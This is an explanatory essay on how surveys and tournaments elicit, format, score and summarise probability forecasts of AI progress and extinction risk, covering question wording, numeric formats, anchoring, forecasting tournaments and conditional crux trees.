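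The expert should answer 36% when asked about the panel's choice, despite believing that rapid progress has only a 23% chance. Even if the panel is unbiased, with a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress is rapid, the expert should still answer 28%.

The actual question was about the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", which adds a difficulty. Suppose the expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The probability-weighted average is again 36%, but the single most probable result is 20%. As titotal explains, the best answer depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. The institute uses a method based on squared errors, which makes the weighted average the best answer. Few people filling in a long survey are likely to have worked this out.

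The calculation can also be run backwards, to find out what an expert who answered 23% believed. If p is the probability of rapid progress and the panel would split as above,

0.90p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.23,

which gives p ≈ 4%. With shares of 90% and 10%, p is about 16%. Only an expert who expected the whole panel to judge correctly would mean 23%. So would an expert who misread the question and simply gave the chance of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misunderstanding the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, since the scenarios filled three and a half pages. If everyone had misread it as a question about the chance of rapid progress, the institute's original summary would have been right by accident.

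Murphy and Ezra Karger, also of the institute, defended the question. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so the institute could never score a direct forecast of it, but it can count the panel's votes. Karger also gave the example of Bob, who is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own verdict would be useless, but he might still predict his colleagues' verdicts well. Karger argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report, because each main finding rested on several pieces of evidence.

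The need for scoring is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not to leave out the direct question. As titotal points out, a 50% answer could come from an expert who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel completely, or from one who has a different view of AI and thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal suggests asking first for the probability of each scenario, then for the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of panellists who would recognise rapid progress if it happened.

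By December 2025, the institute had corrected the sentence in its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but it no longer tells readers how likely rapid progress is, which is what most of them want to know.

Murphy also said that the institute was testing how wording affected the panel's answers and would publish more about this. The institute doesn't seem to have published such a test of the scenario question. The closest evidence comes from a separate group of 121 economists and AI specialists, who forecast the same scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median for rapid progress was 10%, compared with 20% among LEAP's experts in February and March 2026. But different people answered at different times, so the wording may not explain the gap.

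### What resolution criteria settle

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. They make people agree on what counts as the event before it occurs, when nobody knows whose forecast a particular rule will favour. They also let people score forecasters and learn whose estimates to trust.

In the panel's 2026 forecasts, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

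Without the rule, forecasters could have argued for months about whether the event had happened. But someone who wanted to know whether governments would step in when a model seemed dangerous would have learned more from the order than from the ruling. A reader who saw only that the question was still open might conclude that no government had intervened.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no rule for settling forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked what would be feasible, and for individual tasks they defined this as what a leading laboratory could achieve within a year if it chose to. This definition measures AI's ability better than a count of products would. However, nobody can observe what a laboratory could have achieved but didn't attempt, so forecasters can't settle a bet on it until somebody builds the machines.

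LEAP lets its panel decide by vote, both for the scenarios and for AGI. This produces a definite result, but the text the panellists are judging is still vague. According to Murphy, some people thought in 2025 that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard, reading the same description, put the chance of AI reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. Much of that gap must come from different readings of phrases such as "capable assisting technology", and a vote in 2030 would partly measure such differences.

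If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to apply the rules, so forecasters have to be scored on something else. Milestones such as HLMI are a common substitute. A commenter on *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)*, a forum post about the 2023 survey, objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed either milestone. A system might be able to design a deadly virus while still being worse than a person at laying bricks. On this view, a late date for HLMI is not reassuring, and a forecaster with an excellent record on such milestones might still be wrong about the danger.

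Forecasters can also use smaller disasters as substitutes for larger ones, but people disagree about what a smaller disaster would imply. Some LEAP panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Two forecasters could agree on a 62% chance of a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and agree on how to decide whether it had happened. If it happened, one might still lower their estimate of the chance of extinction while the other raised theirs.

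## Asking for numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". As Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the report's author expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

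Writing "30%" would have prevented this. But people can give a probability in several numerical formats, and the format can change their answer, especially when the probability is very small.

### Percentages, sliders, odds and ranges

Most surveys ask for a percentage. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 100% means an event is certain to happen, 50% means it is as likely as not, and 0% means it is certain not to happen. It described anything between 0% and 50% only as more likely not to happen. A respondent who answers in whole numbers can express a one-in-a-million chance only as 0%, which means impossible, or as 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

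People also round their estimates. In the forecasting tournaments that Friedman and colleagues studied, 49% of forecasts were multiples of 10% and another 25% were other multiples of 5%. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may have estimated it carefully, or may have picked a small round number.

A slider makes small probabilities even harder to express. If it is 10 centimetres long and runs from 0% to 100%, 1% lies a millimetre from the end and 0.1% a tenth of a millimetre. A survey designer could instead space the slider by log-odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The log-odds are 0 for 50%, about −1 for 9%, about −2 for 1% and about −3 for 0.1%, so these four answers would be roughly evenly spaced. But if the labels ran down to one in a billion, respondents might conclude that tiny answers were normal.

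Odds compare the chances for and against an event. They are easy to confuse with the "1 in X" format, since odds of 1 to 3 mean 25% but "1 in 3" means 33%. The difference hardly matters for rare events, where "1 in X" avoids long decimals. But a bigger X means a smaller risk, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Giving both risks the same denominator, as in 14 in 10,000 and 20 in 10,000, avoids the problem.

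Researchers disagree about which numerical format people understand best. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) describes almost three decades of debate over whether people reason better with frequencies, such as 40 out of 100, or with probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports a weather-forecasting experiment in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies, the opposite of earlier findings. This research is mostly about how well people understand numbers they receive, so it doesn't show which format best captures what a forecaster believes.

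A range can show how firmly someone holds an estimate, which a single number hides. Suppose Iris and Jonas both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but Iris thinks anything from 8% to 12% is reasonable and Jonas anything from 0.1% to 40%. A range without a best estimate is hard to use, though. Friedman and colleagues point out that if every probability in a range is equally likely to be the right one, the expected value is the midpoint. The midpoint of 0.1% to 10% is about 5%, but someone who thinks in ratios would put the middle at 1%, which is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top.

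Ranges can also make people seem to agree when they don't. A person who says "0.1% to 20%" and one who says "15% to 60%" can both accept a figure between 15% and 20%, even if their best estimates are 1% and 40%.

Forecasters can also multiply the probabilities of separate steps, but the result may then depend on how many steps they use. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise of an argument for catastrophe, and notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If they never go above 90%, the combined probability can be at most 59% with five premises and 35% with ten. Carlsmith adds that using very few premises can make the estimate too high by hiding how many things have to go wrong.

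### How much accuracy rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues studied whether the detail in numerical forecasts is useful, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. The data included 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015. They covered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

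The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell into and scored it again. On the US intelligence scale, for example, 62% falls under "likely" (55–80%) and becomes 67.5%.

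The table shows how much the scores worsened on the average question and, in brackets, on the median question. The three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and the two bands to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true.

| Forecasters | US scale of seven terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
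| Untrained individuals | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Most forecasters lost very little accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to the US scale. The superforecasters lost the most, but the averages overstate their loss. A forecast of 1% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the score to about 0.005, which is fifty times worse, although both forecasts were good. Such cases affect the medians less.

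The loss of accuracy from rounding also depended on the probability being forecast. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' estimates of 0–14% to the middle of that band, the median score got 32% worse, compared with 1% for estimates near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates slightly improved the median score, probably because many of these estimates were overconfident. AI extinction forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both fall in the 0–14% band, so their precision may be informative when they come from a superforecaster but misleading when they come from someone else.

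Being good at mathematics made little difference to how finely people could usefully divide the probability scale. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped. These findings undermine the idea that Kent's "poets" should be excused from giving numbers.

The experiment probably understates how much information readers lose in practice when forecasters use words, because readers disagree about what the words mean. The forecasters in the experiment all gave numbers, and Friedman and colleagues rounded them afterwards as if every reader would take a term to mean the midpoint of its official band.

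These results don't show whether precision helps in forecasting events decades away. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't address even forecasts over several years. The tournament forecasters also learned repeatedly whether they had been right, which nobody has been able to do with forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the short-run questions from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk. Short-run accuracy therefore can't be used to judge whether the high or the low estimates of that risk are better.

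### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of the experts and superforecasters who took part in that tournament. The organisers also asked 912 college graduates to give their forecasts as percentages. The graduates' median forecasts were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

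The organisers then asked the same group a different question. They showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median chance of extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths from AI extinction fell from 160 million to about 270.

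The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each of them mattered. The organisers tested only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The graduates were also answering for the second time, and being asked again may have made them think their first answers were too high.

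Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed ways to separate the effect of the "1 in X" format from the effect of seeing rare events as examples. One group could see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another could answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

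A follow-up survey suggests that the examples affected people's answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was about as unlikely as anything could be, in which case "1 in 30 million" did not measure their belief.

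This is a case of anchoring, in which a number or scale that people have just seen pulls their answers towards it. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where 10% is a small chance, so a percentage question may pull estimates of extinction risk upwards. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at "maybe like 15%". People mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, so that format may pull estimates down, and a list of rare events would pull them down further.

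Even when members of the public give percentages, their answers vary widely. In an earlier US survey, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

The examples may also have helped people say what they really thought. Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, who first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez had some idea whether stings kill more people than lightning does, and few people have a similar basis for comparing lightning with extinction from AI.

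A probability as small as 1 in 30 million is hard to justify for any subject this uncertain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that an argument for a tiny risk may itself contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake can be much larger than the risk the argument yields. If A stands for the argument being sound, then

P(extinction) = P(extinction | A) × P(A) + P(extinction | not A) × P(not A).

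Suppose someone's reasons for thinking AI harmless imply a risk of 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that those reasons are wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction if they are, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original figure. This suggests that few of the graduates could have defended their second answer, though the calculation doesn't support 2% either.

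The experiment would matter much more if experts' answers were similarly unstable. In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried it on superforecasters or domain experts, and no test on either group seems to have appeared since. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is reasonable, but the public's answers fell by a factor of about 600,000, and even a factor of 600 would cut an estimate of 3% to 0.005%.

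There is some evidence that the tournament's participants could give very small numbers if they wanted to, and were not confined to ordinary percentages. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that several superforecasters answered exactly zero. Among the other forecasts of annual extinction risk, the 95th percentile was at least 66,500 times the 5th in each of four categories. Participants who gave very small numbers might still have given different ones if the question had been in another format.

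The institute has planned other tests. Morris, writing with the institute's staff, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them, so just asking about extinction may raise the estimate. One proposed remedy is asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. In 2024 Karger said that in early data from a few hundred people, some methods were more accurate than others for unlikely events, but didn't know whether this would hold up.

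### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks a single probability is the wrong tool for AI risk because it mixes randomness with ignorance. *Beyond P(doom)* suggests two further measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

On Lohn's half-hidden die, with one star and two blanks showing, belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance. If all six faces were visible, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability of a star.

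An expert can describe an AI catastrophe in the same way, by dividing 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. Lohn converts this to a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N),

which gives 1/3 for the die. The measures could show that two experts disagree about less than their probabilities suggest. At the start of Rosenberg's study, the sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have had the same belief:

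| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

These two would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. They could usefully discuss whether there are good reasons to expect safety. Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups were like this, and thinks their arguments point to different levels of belief.

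The probabilities in the table depend heavily on the conversion formula, which leaves out ignorance. If both people instead split their ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the sceptic's probability would be about 25% and the concerned person's about 50%, shrinking the gap from 250-fold to twofold.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%, because each adds evidence for it and neither adds any against it. If the remainder represents certainty of safety, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules an analyst uses. Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming.

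The words "belief" and "plausibility" are also easily misunderstood because they are already familiar, which Lohn counts as an advantage. The computational linguists who were asked whether an AI catastrophe was "plausible" presumably did not subtract the evidence against it from 100%. A survey would have to explain the calculation, and a newspaper that reported "experts find AI catastrophe 99.85% plausible" would mislead almost everyone.

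If belief in a disaster is 0.05% and its plausibility is 99.85%, a minister still can't work out how much to spend on preventing it without deciding how to treat the ignorance between those two figures. Lohn recommends asking about the evidence for and against a catastrophe as well as its probability. That seems the best use of the idea, since the answers can explain where a probability came from without replacing it.

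### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more strongly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that forecasts of human extinction from AI can be worthwhile as research or for private decisions, but reject them as a basis for public policy. Governments must justify burdensome measures, such as restricting the open release of AI models, to the people they burden. Narayanan and Kapoor think no existing estimate of extinction risk can provide that justification.

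They consider three sources for a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that even after months of debate in the tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

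One reply is that every event is unique in some way. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite this argument and show that forecasters can improve their accuracy on unique political events. This is a good answer to people who think unique events can't have probabilities, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A country leaving the eurozone would be new, but countries have left other international agreements. Forecasters can also test themselves on hundreds of political questions, which they can't do with extinctions.

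Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whether someone overestimates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

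That number depends on the set-up, in which 99% of the events have probabilities above 1% and therefore reveal nothing about the second forecaster's fault. Someone who wanted to find the fault would ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the probability of that result, assuming 1% was right each time, is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A few hundred questions could thus identify a forecaster who gives one-in-a-million events a 1% chance. But the test works only when there are hundreds of comparable events to ask about. A forecaster who did well on lightning and bee stings could still be wrong about AI, so the lack of comparable events is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

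Another reply is that decision-makers have no alternative to using such estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. It argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, and a minister who rejects a treaty on AI because the risk is "negligible" is relying on a forecast too. But it doesn't follow that any particular estimate deserves trust. The minister could instead look for measures that are worth taking whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.

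*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the worry that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could justify almost any precaution. It dismisses this worry for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". But whether the college graduates gave tiny probabilities depended on how the organisers asked, which weakens that response.

### False precision

People who distrust numerical forecasts often say that numbers make forecasters seem to know more than they do. Friedman and colleagues quote the US National Intelligence Council, which wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". They also quote a question from a leading intelligence textbook about what distinguishes a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, except greater conviction.

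The results on rounding partly answer the textbook's question about forecasters. In forecasts a few months ahead, the difference between 60% and 70% carries information, though not much for the average forecaster. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's coauthors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a concern, but that using words or too few categories discards information from the most accurate forecasters. Nobody has shown that such small differences carry information in forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, where a forecaster may be unable to distinguish 6% from 7%, or even 1% from 10%.

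The Council worried that readers may give a number more weight than its author intended, which the rounding study didn't test. Carlsmith, who put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%, asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He gives them anyway because he thinks they communicate his best guesses better than "significant risk" would, and make disagreement more productive. But readers may repeat the number without the warning, just as some headlines repeated Hubinger's 10% without its ten-year time frame.

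A forecaster can avoid false precision by giving a range with a best estimate, such as "somewhere between 1% and 20%, most likely about 5%". Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can then see that they disagree.

Two people can be sure they disagree only if they have answered in the same format. Suppose Iris has told one survey that the chance of extinction from AI is 2%, and Jonas, after seeing a list of rare accidents, has told another that it is 1 in a million. The same college graduates gave two sets of answers that were even further apart. Iris and Jonas should each answer both questions. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design, giving 1,147 people the same questions twice in different formats. If Iris's estimate is far higher than Jonas's in both formats, they probably do disagree. But they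 won't know from the numbers whether they disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how easily people could control it, or something else.

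## Questions that find where people disagree

A group can check whether its shared wording hides a disagreement by asking each member for both a probability word and a number for the same event and date. If everybody who chose "unlikely" gives a figure close to 15%, they agree, but if their figures range from 0.1% to 40%, they disagree despite choosing the same word. The group can then use slower methods, such as interviews and structured debates, to look for the beliefs behind the difference.

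### A test for hidden disagreement

The test splits up the variance of the numbers, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If p is the number a person gives, then

Var(p) = E[Var(p | word)] + Var(E[p | word]).

The hidden variance, E[Var(p | word)], is the average variance of p among people who chose the same word. Someone who hears only the words can't see any of it. The visible variance, Var(E[p | word]), is the variance between the averages of the word groups. A listener gets at least a hint of it from the different words.

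Here is an invented group of ten people:

| Word | Numbers given | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30% | 11.3% |
| Likely | 55, 65, 80 and 90% | 72.5% |

The variance is about 110 among those who said "unlikely" and 181 among those who said "likely". Weighting these by the size of each group gives a hidden variance of

0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 181 ≈ 138.

The variance of all ten numbers is 1,036, so the words hide about 13% of it. In base-10 log-odds, that share is more than twice as large.

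| | Percentages | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variance | 138 | 0.241 |
| Visible variance | 898 | 0.635 |
| Total variance | 1,036 | 0.876 |
| Share hidden by the words | 13% | 28% |

The results differ because percentages make small probabilities look close together. The "unlikely" answers range from 1% to 30%, a 42-fold increase in the odds. The "likely" answers range from 55% to 90%, which is wider in percentage points (35 compared with 29) but only about a 7-fold increase in the odds. In log-odds, the people who said "unlikely" therefore account for more than four-fifths of the hidden variance. This makes log-odds the better scale for extinction forecasts, which are often very small. But an answer of exactly 0% has no log-odds, so the researcher has to replace it with some small number, and the choice affects the result.

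Now suppose that all ten people accept the sentence "a catastrophe is possible". There is only one word group, so the visible variance is zero and the word hides all of the variance, on either scale. The same thing happened on Kent's Board, where everyone had agreed to "serious possibility".

The share of variance that a word hides means little without the total variance. If ten people all say "unlikely" and give numbers between 9% and 11%, the word again hides 100% of the variance, but the total is tiny. The total is also tiny if people choose different words but give nearly equal numbers, and then they disagree only about wording.

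The test also needs several people per word. If ten people choose ten different words, each word group has one member and the hidden variance is zero, whatever they believe. A short fixed list of words prevents this. It would help to have half the group give the number before the word, since someone who has just written "unlikely" may pick a number to match. Everyone should use the same numerical format.

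### Summaries that hide the spread again

Asking for numbers achieves little if the published summary leaves out how far apart the answers were. The median of the ten invented answers is 25%, though nobody gave that answer, and the median would be the same if everybody had said 25%.

A confidence interval can make this worse, because readers may take a narrow one as a sign of agreement. The charts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey show the average forecast for each year with a 95% confidence interval, which is narrower than in 2022. In the caption, Grace and colleagues warn that the interval narrowed because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions converged. Nearly four times as many people took part as in 2022, which would have made the interval about half as wide even if opinions were just as scattered as before.

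Adamczewski replaced the confidence interval with a band containing the middle half of the individual forecasts. A band containing 95% of them would have covered almost the whole chart. The middle half of the forecasts put the chance of full automation by 2103 anywhere from 25% to 100%. The raw answers are just as scattered. When asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 15% of respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more.

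Even this band reflects more than disagreement. Adamczewski notes that it is wide partly because respondents answered differently worded questions. Some people at opposite edges might have given closer answers to the same question.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement about small risks. In one of Adamczewski's examples, two people give 1% and 10%, and the mean is 5.5%. If the lower answer falls to 0.1%, a tenth of what it was, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method reflects the change better, but it also means that a carelessly chosen extreme number can change the result a lot. Publishing the individual answers avoids having to choose between the two methods.

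### What four months of argument changed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether argument could bring forecasts closer together. Its 169 participants were a mixture of superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

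These were the median forecasts of human extinction caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

The two groups' forecasts are furthest apart for 2030 when compared as ratios, but for 2100 when compared in percentage points.

Forecasts differed much more within each group than between the two groups, even though the medians suggest two camps. Half of the 88 superforecasters who answered for 2100 gave 0.38% or less, and some of that half disagreed with one another by many powers of ten. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. Knowing that someone is an AI expert therefore helps little in predicting their forecast.

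Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, since people who do that and share their evidence should move closer together. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. As support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This pattern fits their explanation but does not establish it, because people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would make the same forecasts.

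By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters underestimated it more.

The tournament also showed hidden disagreement that people's own forecasts can't reveal. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so they underestimated how much others disagreed with them.

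A researcher can look for this mistake by asking each person to predict the others' answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a scored version called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams learn within days how well they did, even if the event is 25 years away. If Kent's colleagues on the Board had tried to guess one another's odds, they would have discovered their disagreement the same afternoon.

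Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting others' opinions, so a team could score well by guessing a popular error. Teams could also collude or settle on an obvious answer. The proposal includes rules meant to make careful forecasting the best strategy. A popular error doesn't matter for finding hidden disagreement, because the aim is only to learn whether people know what others think.

### Conditional trees

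People who know that their numbers differ can try to find out why by looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind. Near-term cruxes are especially useful because people will live to see the answers.

A conditional tree is a diagram of such questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues built trees for AI risk by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, often 2030, and that would greatly raise this probability. They picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming that the event had happened. They repeated the process for later dates, usually two, with each event building on the one before.

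The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and scored them by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give a compact formula. If p is someone's probability of the outcome, uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the crux has a probability q of happening, and the person would move to p₁ if it happens and p₀ if it doesn't, its value is

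VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀).

Suppose Karin puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 30% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower that estimate to 5% if it doesn't, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Her uncertainty about catastrophe is 0.469 bits, and the formula gives the question of whether the sign will appear by 2030 a value of 0.064 bits, or about 14% of that uncertainty.

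A more dramatic sign might move her forecast to 60%. But if she gives it only a 1% chance of appearing, she is already almost sure of the answer, and she expects asking about it to remove just 2% of her uncertainty. Several interviewees proposed dramatic but improbable events like this.

McCaslin and colleagues had eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven concerned experts rate a selection of the questions. The average superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25%, and the average expert put it at 16.8%. The table shows how much of their uncertainty they expected each question to remove, on average.

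| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds poorly | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
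| By 2070, AI investment is high but safety is difficult and politically neglected | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm, and the experts from questions about whether anyone had managed to align capable AI systems with human intentions. A debate that focused on one of these subjects could fail to change the views of half its audience, even if it settled the facts.

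The interviews produced better questions than the most popular ones on two forecasting websites. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular questions. The best popular question removed only 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

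The averages come from very few people, so one enthusiastic person can raise them a lot. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing. The researchers also had trouble telling in advance which questions would do well. To check their selection, they included a low-ranked question about AI systems buying goods on their own. The experts rated it second among the questions for 2030.

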